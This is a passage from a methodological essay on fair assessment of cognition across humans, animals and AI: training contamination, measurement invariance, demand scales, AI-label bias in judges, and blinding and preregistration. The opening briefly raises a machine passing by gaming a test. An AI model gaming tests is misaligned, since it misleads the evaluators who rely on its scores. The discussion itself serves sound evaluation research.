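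A machine could also pass falsely without gaming the test. It might process strong and weak signals in different ways and feel nothing, and nobody knows how likely that is. Monkeys have brains like ours and share our ancestry, which makes it more likely that the same results have the same cause. A test could therefore be valid for both monkeys and machines and still be stronger evidence about monkeys. Dung accepts that a machine could pass without being conscious, but replies that the same doubt applies to bees and octopuses, whose brains are very different from ours. This is a fair point against anyone who is confident about bees and dismissive of machines, but it doesn't show that a pass is equally strong evidence about monkeys and machines.

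This difficulty mostly disappears for cognition. If the function is learning how a cue relates to a target, a machine that uses the relation because of its past trials has learned it, whether or not it feels anything.

Dung's condition needs adjusting, though, because training is also the normal way to acquire an ability. A child who can add has usually had lessons in adding, and her teachers may well have had a test in mind. The assessor should therefore ask whether the training gave the system the ability or only the answers. If a child who has practised adding solves sums she has never seen, the practice is no reason to discount her success.

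### When the discount becomes an exception in disguise

An assessor can also use a system's origin as an excuse to dismiss evidence. One sign of this is that no possible result would change her mind. The Ethics Blog (2025), writing about sentience, says that because artificial systems train on human data, behavioural and functional markers are unreliable and cannot count as evidence. But an unreliable marker is still weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and it would be no evidence only if the ratio were exactly 1.

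The difference between weak evidence and no evidence grows as results accumulate. With starting odds of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 1.5, six independent passes raise the probability to 0.74. With a ratio of 1, it stays at 0.2 even after a thousand passes. Someone who assigns a ratio of 1 to every behavioural test of a machine's memory or planning, including tests it could not have encountered before, has decided the question in advance. Starting odds of one to a billion would have nearly the same effect. To avoid this, the assessor can write down before testing which results would be enough for a positive verdict.

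Ullman says researchers should presume that language models lack theory of mind, and that doubt could be reasonable even about a model that passes many variations of the tests. But his doubt is about the process that produces the answers, and he believes silicon could in principle reproduce any human mental ability. Evidence about the process could therefore change the conclusion.

Looking inside a system is also a good way to check whether someone is using origin as evidence. Suppose researchers examine a model's internals and show that it tracks what each character has seen, and that its answers about new stories depend on this tracking. It then hardly matters whether the model read about Sally and Anne in training, just as the leaked exam paper stops mattering once the pupil has explained the subject at length and answered unexpected questions. Someone who still discounts the model because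 of its training has made origin part of the definition of the ability without defending that choice.

The other sign is that the assessor discounts only machines. Suppose parents rehearse twenty Sally-Anne stories with their child, always praising the same answer. The child's chance of passing without understanding might rise from 0.1 to 0.6, and a pass would then leave the probability that she understands false beliefs at 0.27, the same as for the model. A pass would also add very little evidence about an adult who remembers the test from a psychology course, though the assessor would start with much higher odds because most adults understand false beliefs.

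The same reasoning applies to trained animals. A dog that has received hundreds of treats for looking behind a screen may look there out of habit, so success on that test would no longer be good evidence of object permanence. But training isn't always a reason for doubt. Schwitzgebel and Pober contrast ordinary parrot mimicry with Alex, a trained grey parrot who said "four corner paper" when he saw square pieces of paper. They treat his words as genuine signals because the words referred to what was in front of him.

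Equal treatment also means not discounting a result when the reason for discounting it is absent. A robot that learned only by moving through mazes, with no human text or recordings, has had no chance to pick up people's criteria for theory of mind. If it passed a test that uses no words, the assessor would still have to rule out other simple explanations, but she could not attribute the result to contamination or mimicry. Whether she is testing the robot, the rehearsed child or the dog, she has to find out what the subject has practised and then test it on something new.

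## Comparing scores across humans, animals and machines

Using new items keeps prior practice from distorting a comparison between two subjects, but the scores can still mislead if some items also require an unrelated skill that one subject finds harder. Suppose a woman and a language model take a reasoning test of twenty items that neither has practised. She gets 15 right and the model gets 13. Five of the items also require counting letters, which is easy for her and hard for a model that receives text in chunks instead of letters. The two may reason equally well, and the model may have scored two points lower because of the counting.

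### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have the same problem when they compare groups of people. A sum about cricket scores is harder for a child who doesn't know the game, even if she is as good at arithmetic as her classmates. A test without this problem has measurement invariance, which William Meredith defined in 1993. In symbols:

P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

P is probability, X is the score, θ (theta) is the ability the test is supposed to measure, G is the subject's group, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation means that subjects of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. If you know how good a child is at arithmetic, knowing where she grew up should not help you predict her score on an arithmetic test.

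Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call measurement invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. If a test lacks it, they say, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures is different in the two groups. Groups can differ in ability, and so in their average scores, without violating measurement invariance.

### An item that is harder for one group

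The Rasch model is a simple formula for how ability and difficulty combine:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, and exp is the exponential function. A subject whose ability equals b succeeds half the time.

Suppose the woman and the model both have a reasoning ability of 1, and every item on the test has a difficulty of 0 for people. She has a 73% chance of solving each one. If counting letters raises the difficulty of an item to 1.5 for the model, its chance of solving that item is 38%. With fifteen plain items and five that require counting, she would get 14.6 right on average and the model 12.9. An assessor who didn't know about this effect would use the human difficulty for the five counting items and conclude from the 38% that the model's ability is −0.5.

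An assessor can find an item that is unusually hard for models by comparing people and models that did equally well on the rest of the test. If the models solve the item much less often than the people do, it is harder for models than their ability explains, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. In the Rasch model, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals θ − b, where θ is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the people solve the item 73% of the time and the models 38%, θ − b is 1 for the people and −0.5 for the models, so the item is 1.5 units harder for models. The assessor needs many attempts to establish this, since a subject with a 73% chance of success still fails more than a quarter of the time.

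The method works only if she already trusts some of the other items. Suppose she has just two items and gets these results:

| | Plain item | Item with counting |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 73% |
| Models | 73% | 38% |

Perhaps the models have the same ability as the people, and counting makes the second item 1.5 units harder for them. Or perhaps the models' ability is only −0.5 and the second item is no harder for them than for people, but the plain item is 1.5 units easier for them because their training data contained many like it. Both explanations predict exactly these percentages, so giving the same two items to more people and models wouldn't show which is correct.

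The assessor has to assume that at least one item, called an anchor, is equally hard for both groups. With twenty items, she might assume that most are equally hard and suspect the ones that stand out. But if all twenty require reading long English sentences, and this makes each one 1.5 units harder for one group, no item will stand out, and the results will look the same as if that group had less ability.

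She therefore needs a reason from outside the scores to trust an anchor. For example, she could tell both groups how many letters there are and see whether the gap closes. She could also write new plain items after the models' training has ended, which would make the second explanation less likely.

### Universal psychometrics

It is hard to think of even one anchor item for a person and a slime mould. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, asked how far a single test could go in covering people, animals, plants, machines and even groups of them. Universal psychometrics is the wider project of measuring cognitive abilities in any kind of subject, with or without a single test. Their account of a universal test has three main requirements:

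1. *Define the ability as a task first.* The task is an information-processing problem with a scoring rule, and the tester thinks about particular subjects only later.
2. *Derive difficulty from the task itself.* In one such test, subjects continue a series, and its difficulty depends roughly on how long and slow a program has to be to produce it. It doesn't depend on how many people fail.
3. *Give each subject a suitable interface.* The interface must not add information about the task or hide any.

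Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. A tester who let her answer by blinking would have changed the interface but not the questions.

The third requirement is harder to meet than it sounds, because two interfaces can carry the same information and still differ in difficulty. An ordinary sudoku and the same sudoku in a reversible code contain the same information, but only the second needs decoding. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that converting a task from one form to another may require computation. This is the same problem that arose with counting letters.

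The tester also has to find the right speed, level of detail and rewards for each subject. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a universal test must adapt to the subject, and that it amounts to trying many versions of a less universal test and taking the best result. This helps the tester avoid missing an ability, but it makes failure hard to interpret, because the next version might have worked. It also gives a subject more chances to succeed by guessing, so the tester should repeat the most successful version before trusting the score.

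An early prototype intelligence test gave people and fairly simple learning programs the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people didn't clearly outperform the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought this showed that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. Rejecting a test only because the expected side failed to win would be circular, but they also list independent faults, such as its simple patterns and the absence of social behaviour, which could make it measure the wrong thing even if every kind of subject can take it.

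Ordinary IQ tests are not an easy substitute. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that scored relatively well on many of them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet explains that developers can achieve such scores by seeing what kinds of problem a test contains, solving them in general form and writing the solution into the program. The score then reflects the developers' intelligence, as in Block's stored-table machine.

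### ADeLe's scales of task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more practical method, ADeLe, which rates each test item by what it requires. It has 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or above. Most are for abilities, such as logical reasoning, or for areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. The Sally-Anne test, for instance, might be rated 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

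GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions of the levels. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then gave the items to 15 language models. To measure one ability, they kept only the items on which no other demand was rated higher than the demand for that ability, and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. They defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

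For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. If the test repeated each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times, its percentage correct would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict which items each model would solve. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the model solved gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect predictions give 1. They compared this method with a language model they trained to predict success from each question's text.

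| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version published in *Nature*, says the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be the AUROC, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o in the preprint. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean 88% of the predictions are right.

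The predictions are good evidence that the ratings describe something that affects models' performance, but they aren't evidence of measurement invariance. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, so each predictor could learn how hard a level-3 item is for its own model. The predictions could therefore be accurate even if level 3 were much harder for one model than for another.

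All 15 subjects were language models, so a comparison with people would require even more evidence. Someone rating demands might also rate counting the letters in a word as easy because it is easy for people. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that a moderate set of basic capabilities may appear in humans, animals and machines. This is plausible, but the first version of ADeLe contains only text, so it can't test this on animals.

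### Calibrating the scales to people

A level of 4 in logical reasoning and a level of 4 in natural science aren't necessarily equally impressive. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such levels comparable by tying them to the share of the world's population that could solve an item. If p is this share, the level is −log_B(p). If the base B is 10, an item that 10% of people can solve is at level 1, and one that 1% can solve is at level 2. Romero and colleagues estimate the base separately for each ability.

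The researchers took human results from five sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. These samples don't represent the world's population, so the researchers gave a language model each item, a description of the people who had taken it and their success rate. The model then estimated the success rate for the whole world, taking into account age, schooling and forgetting, among other things. The researchers tested the method by using subgroups to predict the results of full samples, and they report low errors for the best versions. But no one has given these items to a representative sample of humanity, so the most important step, the estimate for the whole world, remains unchecked. After calibration, current AI systems compared better with people in knowledge than in other abilities.

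This makes "human level" clearer, but the scale measures how rare a skill is among people. Hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers without pen and paper, so a pocket calculator would score very high in quantitative reasoning. Romero and colleagues point to evidence that people's and models' errors are correlated, for example in addition and anagrams. But even if people and models usually find the same items hard, an item that requires counting letters can be much harder for a model. The scale would also be of little use for animals, because level 0 means that nearly all people succeed, and that would cover most of what psychologists test in dogs or crows.

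### Capability profiles

A single score can also hide the lack of a basic ability. Employers don't usually check whether adult applicants can remember an instruction for a minute, because nearly all of them can. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that nobody can assume an AI system has such abilities. They compare benchmark scores with being told that a high jumper cleared 85% of her attempts, which is less useful than knowing that she can clear two metres.

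Researchers rated benchmark items from 0 to 5 on 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory, control of attention and understanding of other people. They tested their method on simulated agents before profiling six AI systems. The profiles varied more between capabilities than between model families. The researchers also asked 410 employees in six occupational areas how important each capability was for their work, and combined the answers with the profiles.

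The employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it a task needs. The result can therefore suggest where to try a system, but can't show that the system meets a task's requirements. Prunty and colleagues say that people could in principle take a selection of the same items and receive comparable profiles. A shared set of scales makes it possible to check for measurement invariance, but doesn't establish it.

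*Machine Psychometrics* proposes a different kind of profile, the "Machine Mindprint", with eight parts. These include whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, how well it resists suggestion, and whether its behaviour drifts over time. Two models with the same accuracy could differ in how easily a confident but mistaken user changes their answers. The proposal is conceptual, and several parts concern trustworthiness more than cognition. Its main contribution here is to choose traits by how artificial systems differ from one another instead of copying the categories of a human test.

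### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

Researchers who question giving human tests to language models have two main reasons. First, test makers select and score items using a sample from a particular population, and the items may work differently in another. A college entrance exam, for example, wouldn't be a good test of young children. Second, the trait itself may not transfer. Psychologists define personality by how people differ from one another in thinking, feeling and behaving, and language models may differ from one another in other ways.

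A human-like average on a personality questionnaire is weak evidence that a model has a human-like personality. These questionnaires often include statements with opposite meanings, and testers reverse the scores for one kind. If half the statements are reverse-scored, a model that answers 4 to everything on a scale from 1 to 5 gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average of 3 looks human, since average scores for the five main traits in one human sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

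### Whether the structure of human scores reappears in models

Most of the evidence on this comes from personality questionnaires. To measure open-mindedness, one of them asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. A question's loading measures how closely the answers follow a trait, and the squared loading is the share of the variation in the answers that the trait explains. Among 470 people, this question had a loading of 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

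This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 470 people had different personalities, while the 100 sets of answers came from one model and may have varied mostly by chance. One person who filled in the form 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4's answers to them didn't vary at all. However, they report that they also failed to find measurement invariance in their earlier experiments for *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) when models answered as various invented characters.

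*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a test in which three language models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. This tendency shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points. The five human traits didn't emerge from the models' answers, but a standard check of whether items give consistent answers sometimes still gave good results, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed the problem.

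Invariance can also fail between models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models that answered a 44-item personality questionnaire on behalf of simulated people. When the models received only demographic information, each pair differed significantly in the loadings of 16 to 22 items.

These findings bear only indirectly on cognition. Personality items have no right answers, and a tendency to agree with every item won't help a model answer multiplication questions. The evidence on cognitive tests is less clear. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers who looked for underlying abilities in models' benchmark scores found different ones within a few months, as the set of models changed. Sühr and colleagues add that benchmark scores may be correlated because models differ in size and amount of training data. Both points are reasons not to assume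 that abilities go together in models as they do in people, though neither shows that models lack particular abilities. A person who is good at difficult algebra can almost certainly do simple sums, but an assessor should test a model on both.

Sühr and colleagues show that a human test needs new validation before its scores can mean the same thing for AI, which is a weaker conclusion than their slogan. They don't show that validation must fail, and they accept that some traits of AI systems might overlap with human ones. Their argument is also stronger against statements like "this model has the IQ of an average adult", which depends on how scores are related to one another in people, than against "this model added 48 of 50 new pairs of numbers correctly", which reports success at a stated task.

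### Equal standards with different tests

Under the equal-standards rule, testers should keep the definition of the ability, the controls and the strictness of the criteria the same for every system, but they can change the questions or the equipment. They already give a deaf person a written test and a blind person an oral one to measure the same ability.

Suppose an experimenter hides food under one of four cups, waits, and then lets a crow choose by pulling a cup over with its beak, or a child choose by pointing. If both choose correctly much more often than chance, and the experimenter has excluded smell and accidental cues, both have remembered where the food was. If the crow succeeds after a ten-minute wait and the child only after a five-minute wait, the crow doesn't necessarily have the better memory, because the child may have been bored or the crow may have wanted the food more.

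The experimenter could give children the crow's version as well as their own, to see whether the versions are equally hard. This would help, but it would show only that they are equally hard for children. Different conclusions therefore need different evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Both systems have the function | A valid test for each system |
| One system did better on this task | The same task and scoring, with the conditions stated |
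| One system has more of the ability | Measurement invariance, or a justified link between the two tests |

Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition of validity that could apply to every test in the first row. The ability must exist, and changes in it must cause changes in the score. For both programs and animals, researchers can look for this kind of evidence that a test measures memory. With a program, they can alter a component that they think stores information and see whether the score falls. With an animal, they may have to rely on the effects of training, age or a drug.

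Test makers should ask for evidence that a test is valid for a new population whenever they move it to one, including another group of people. Asking for this evidence before giving a child's test to a language model is therefore not an exception based on the model's origin. Accepting a child's test for crows without any check while demanding full validation for programs would be such an exception.

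Many assessments need only the first row of the table. An assessor can show that a snail and a robot both habituate by tapping the snail and flashing a light at the robot, as long as she runs the same controls on both. If the snail's response falls by 60% and the robot's by 40%, she can't conclude that the snail habituates better, because a stronger tap or a dimmer flash might have reversed the order.

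## Keeping judges' intuitions out of the verdict

A record of withdrawal responses that get progressively weaker looks the same whether it came from a snail or a robot, but the person reading it usually knows which it was and may judge the robot more strictly without noticing. Most of the evidence that such knowledge affects people's judgments comes from experiments in which researchers vary whether readers think a person or an AI wrote a text.

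### Experiments that change the label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, studied replies to people who had described an emotional situation. A person or a chatbot wrote each reply, and the researchers separately varied who the recipient thought had written it. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* adds that when people were correctly told who had written the reply, they felt equally heard by the chatbot and the person.

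Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which AI wrote the replies, including those labelled as human. In one study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed was being written by either an AI or another participant. Those who believed a person wrote the reply rated it as more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated this study with 272 people and a different language model, and found a difference of 0.47.

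Empathy is only partly cognitive. People may want a reply to come from someone who cares, so feeling less heard on learning that nobody was listening isn't necessarily a mistake. Cognitive empathy matters most here. It means recognising what someone else feels or thinks, and is close to theory of mind. The label seems to affect this part less. Rubin and colleagues found that the label's effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing emotions and caring. In Zhao's replication, the difference in cognitive empathy was not statistically significant.

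Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested this with 100 pieces of relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each reader saw the same authorship label on every piece, regardless of who had written it. Readers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements such as "The author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee."

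In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no reliable effect on any rating. But the researchers had excluded 288 others who couldn't recall their instructions, so the label may have been easy to miss. In the second experiment, with 500 people, every page repeated the label. Calling the advice AI-generated lowered its average rating for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. It also lowered the average rating for emotional empathy, meaning that the author seems to share the feeling, from 3.41 to 3.08. The label had no reliable effect on ratings for cognitive empathy, which averaged 4.17 for GPT-4's advice and 3.50 for people's.

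The label may still have made a difference, despite the finding of "no reliable effect." Its effect on cognitive empathy had a p-value of 0.04, which would have counted as significant under the more common threshold of 0.05, but Festor and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01.

### Judgments of accuracy, knowledge and quality

Some experiments tested how AI labels affect judgments other than empathy. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathic when the label named an AI, but just as easy to understand. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. *Know Your Author* (2026) found that the label had no reliable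 effect on ratings of short stories.

| What people judged | Participants | Rated lower with an AI label | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to their own experience | 725 | Empathy (d = 0.34) | |
| The same, in the replication | 272 | Empathy (d = 0.47) | Cognitive empathy |
| Relationship advice, first experiment | 641 | | Quality and all three kinds of empathy |
| Relationship advice, second experiment | 500 | Quality (d = 0.26), emotional empathy (d = 0.21) | Cognitive empathy, motivation to help |
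| Medical advice | 1,050 | Empathy (d = 0.27), reliability (d = 0.28) | Ease of understanding |
| Headlines | 4,976 | Accuracy | |
| Short stories | 254 | | All four main ratings |

The label may matter most when readers can't answer the question from the text alone. A reader can tell from the text whether advice is easy to understand, but she needs some knowledge of medicine to judge whether it is medically sound. If she lacks that knowledge, relying on the label isn't necessarily biased, because what she knows about a source can be legitimate evidence, just like other facts about a system's history.

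This excuse is weaker when readers have everything they need in front of them. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) gave people rephrased texts, news summaries and persuasive writing. Without labels, people couldn't tell which texts came from AI. With labels, they preferred the texts labeled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%, and they still preferred texts with that label when the researchers swapped the labels.

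In the experiment closest to a judgment of knowledge, readers weren't told whether a human or an AI had written the messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that about 94% of the people who read AI-written messages thought a human had written them. They rated the writers as better informed than other readers rated the writers of human-written messages. So readers may credit a program with knowledge when they don't know it is a program, although a writer can seem well informed without being so.

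None of these experiments shows how much a label would affect a trained scorer who counts a snail's withdrawals against a written criterion. She has much less room for intuition than someone rating a stranger's empathy. But many assessments of planning or reasoning require judgment, for example about whether an explanation captures the right rule. A bias of a third of a standard deviation could easily change a borderline verdict in such assessments.

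### Attributing too much

Intuition can also favour a machine. Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like properties, such as intentions or emotions, to things that aren't human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic film by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of simple shapes. One proposed explanation is that mistaking a predator for a bush was far more dangerous for our ancestors than mistaking a bush for a predator. The impression that something has a mind is therefore weak evidence that it does, since even moving shapes can produce it.

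Experts are not immune. Freire and colleagues warn that researchers' own wording can assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common such wording is in the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. Their method hides the name of the system in a sentence and asks another language model which pronoun would fit the gap:

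A = log(P(he or she) / P(it))

Suppose the sentence is "The model struggles to remember the question." If the probability of "he" or "she" is 0.06 and the probability of "it" is 0.03, A is log 2. The sentence counts as anthropomorphic because A is above zero. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if it contains at least one such sentence.

By this measure, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

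These figures describe wording and don't show that half of the papers make a mistake. "The model learned the rule" may be accurate if the model passed a good test of learning. Ibrahim and Cheng think such language has often been useful and don't want to ban it.

### Comparing machines with imaginary people

The opposite error is anthropofabulation, Buckner's term for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability.

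*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. One test was for anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The model plays a manager deciding what percentage of a budget to spend on something. In one version, the model is first asked whether it intends to spend more than, say, 87%. If this moves its answer towards 87%, the model shows anchoring.

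Psychologists discovered anchoring by studying people, whose decisions also shift toward a number they have just seen. If this shift meant that language models can't really make decisions, then people couldn't either. Malberg and colleagues tested only models, so anyone claiming that models are worse than people would need to give people the same questions.

Linguists have a similar problem with grammatical mistakes, and they usually excuse people's slips as failures of performance, not competence. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) notes that critics have used the same distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics. He thinks this dismissal may be premature.

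People also seem to attribute fewer mental abilities to animals than their own stated standards would require. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* cites research by Leach and colleagues that found this gap. It was smaller when people judged humans.

### Raising the bar after a success

Critics sometimes make the test harder each time a machine passes it, as defenders of AI often complain, but a critic may also have discovered that the old test was bad.

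In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do little besides play chess. It was then reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, because Deep Blue had shown that a player can win without it. Winning at chess is therefore weaker evidence of general intelligence in any player, including a human.

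A critic who says Deep Blue didn't play chess because it didn't enjoy winning is making an unjustified new demand. The critic hasn't identified a fault in the test, since the rules of chess don't require enjoyment. The critic also wouldn't apply this demand to people, because a bored grandmaster is still playing chess.

A correction to a test is justified only if the assessor identifies a specific fault and shows that the test has it. The correction must also apply to every system that passed the test earlier. If a new control for fatigue casts doubt on a gel's habituation, the assessor should check whether earlier experiments on snails included that control.

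People can also lower the standard. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Under some definitions, a system qualifies if it does better than people on cognitive tasks. He calls these definitions unstable because "the task set can be enlarged or narrowed after the fact". A sceptic can add a task that the newest system fails, and a company can drop the tasks that its own system fails. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has independently repeated the scoring, but this problem doesn't depend on his scores, because it arises whenever a definition doesn't list the tasks.

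He suggests fixing the threshold in advance, recording every change, keeping earlier results interpretable, and applying changes only to future results. The last rule is sensible when someone just wants a harder test, but it is too strict when a test turns out to be invalid. Nobody would go on crediting Clever Hans with arithmetic just because he passed before Pfungst found the cues. The record should still show that Hans passed the original test, but the conclusion that he could add should be withdrawn.

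### Writing the criteria before the results

An invented example shows how an assessor can protect a verdict from both errors. She wants to know whether a rat, a person and a program can plan routes. Each learns its way around a maze suited to it. Then a door closes off the usual route, and the subject has to pick one of three others. She repeats this with ten different doors.

Before any subject enters a maze, she writes down that it passes if its first choice is the shortest remaining route at least eight times out of ten. Five or fewer is a failure, and six or seven is undecided. A subject that picked among three routes at random would pass about once in 300 attempts. She also writes down what she will do if a subject doesn't move at all, and which simpler explanations she will test. The rat might smell the food, for instance, so she will sometimes remove the food before the rat chooses.

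She then gives the document to someone else or posts it publicly with a date. Researchers call this preregistration. Preregistering makes it harder to reinterpret a surprising result as what they expected all along. Festor and colleagues, for example, predicted before their first experiment that an AI label would lower ratings of quality, and they had to report that this prediction failed.

### Hiding the source from the scorers

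Next, a colleague removes the names and puts every run in the same format, such as a list of turns. A scorer who sees "left, left, right, stop, back, right" doesn't know whether a rat or a program made those turns. Hiding the source matters most when the scorer has to judge something like whether a subject that turned back after two steps had made a choice or was only looking around. The colleague should also remove timings if they reveal the source, unless the definition of planning depends on speed.

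People still guess whether a person or a program made something when the label is removed. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), some readers of poems weren't told who wrote them. Those who thought a person had written a poem rated it 0.89 points higher than readers of the same poem who thought a program had, a difference about as large as the 0.81-point effect of actual labels in the same study. But readers gave their rating just before they guessed, so liking a poem may have made them think a person wrote it.

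The assessor can ask the scorers to guess the source of each record after scoring it. If they do no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If they are usually right, she should look for what gave the source away and report that the blinding failed.

Language models that act as scorers need blinding too. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared how often judges chose AI-written passages under true labels and under swapped labels, which presented those passages as human-written. Swapping the labels raised the rate by 13.7 percentage points among 556 people and by 34.3 points among 13 AI models. The models showed the same bias when the label said "written by an award-winning AI".

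### Swapping the name in the verdict

Once the scorers have finished, the assessor learns which record belongs to which subject and writes her verdicts. She can then do a substitution check, asking whether each verdict would stand if the same record had come from a rat, a person or a program.

Suppose a rat and a program both chose the shortest route nine times, and a judge is inclined to write that the rat plans but that the program "only searches a map". She should ask whether the rat might also be searching some kind of map, and whether her definition of planning excludes map searching. If it doesn't, both subjects meet the definition.

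The judge may still trust the program's success less if its training included these mazes, just as she would trust a rat's success less if it had practised in them. Without a reason like that, her verdict should not depend on whether the maze-solver is called a rat or a program.

This check is limited because the assessor uses her imagination to correct her intuitions, and the same bias may affect both. A stronger version uses different scorers. *The illusion of empathy* describes an exploratory experiment in which everyone read the same message, but some thought it came from a close friend and others thought it came from a florist they didn't know, Google or an AI system. The assessor could likewise give several scorers the same record under different names and explain the deception afterwards. Any consistent difference between the groups would measure how much the name affects the scores.

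### Scoring people by the same rubric

The person in the maze is there to guard against anthropofabulation. Without a human control, the assessor might assume that people always find the shortest route and treat every wrong turn by the program as a sign that it can't plan.

She should test a fair number of people and score their records blind along with the others. If most of them choose the shortest route only six or seven times out of ten, either her threshold is too high or the maze also requires something else, such as remembering many corridors. She then has to revise the test for every subject and run it again with new mazes. It would be wrong to excuse the people because "everyone knows they can plan" and keep the old threshold for the program.

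The ratings in Festor and colleagues' second experiment show why real human scores are useful. Readers gave human-written advice an average of only 3.50 out of 5 for seeming to detect what the other person felt, and gave GPT-4's advice 4.17. Anyone who assumed that people would score 5 would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4's advice fell short of the human level.

Human performance isn't the pass mark for every function, though. A slime mould doesn't have to habituate as quickly as a person. If people can't take a test, the assessor can try her rubric on a snail or another undisputed case to check that it passes systems that have the function.

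### When scorers can't be blind

Scorers can't always be kept from knowing what kind of system they are judging. Someone watching an octopus open a jar can see that it is an octopus. A long conversation with a chatbot may be recognisable from its style, and rewriting it to disguise the style could remove evidence that the scorers need. The person who chooses the controls also has to know what she is testing, because a test for a rat may need a control for the smell of food, which a program can't detect.

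Blinding part of the process still helps. One person can choose the controls and run the test, while another scores a record that reveals as little as possible. For the octopus, a sensor on the lid could record when the jar opened, so nobody has to judge whether the animal "meant" to open it.

If scorers have to see the whole performance, the assessor should choose people with different expectations. Festor and colleagues found that people with more positive attitudes to AI gave the advice higher ratings on every measure, so a panel of only enthusiasts or only sceptics would be a poor choice. She can ask the scorers what they expect before they start, have them score separately, and publish the expectations with the scores. If the sceptics fail the chatbot and the enthusiasts pass it on the same transcript, she should record the result as undecided and look for a more specific criterion that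 both groups can apply.

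## A worked assessment: neurons, a gel and computer programs playing Pong

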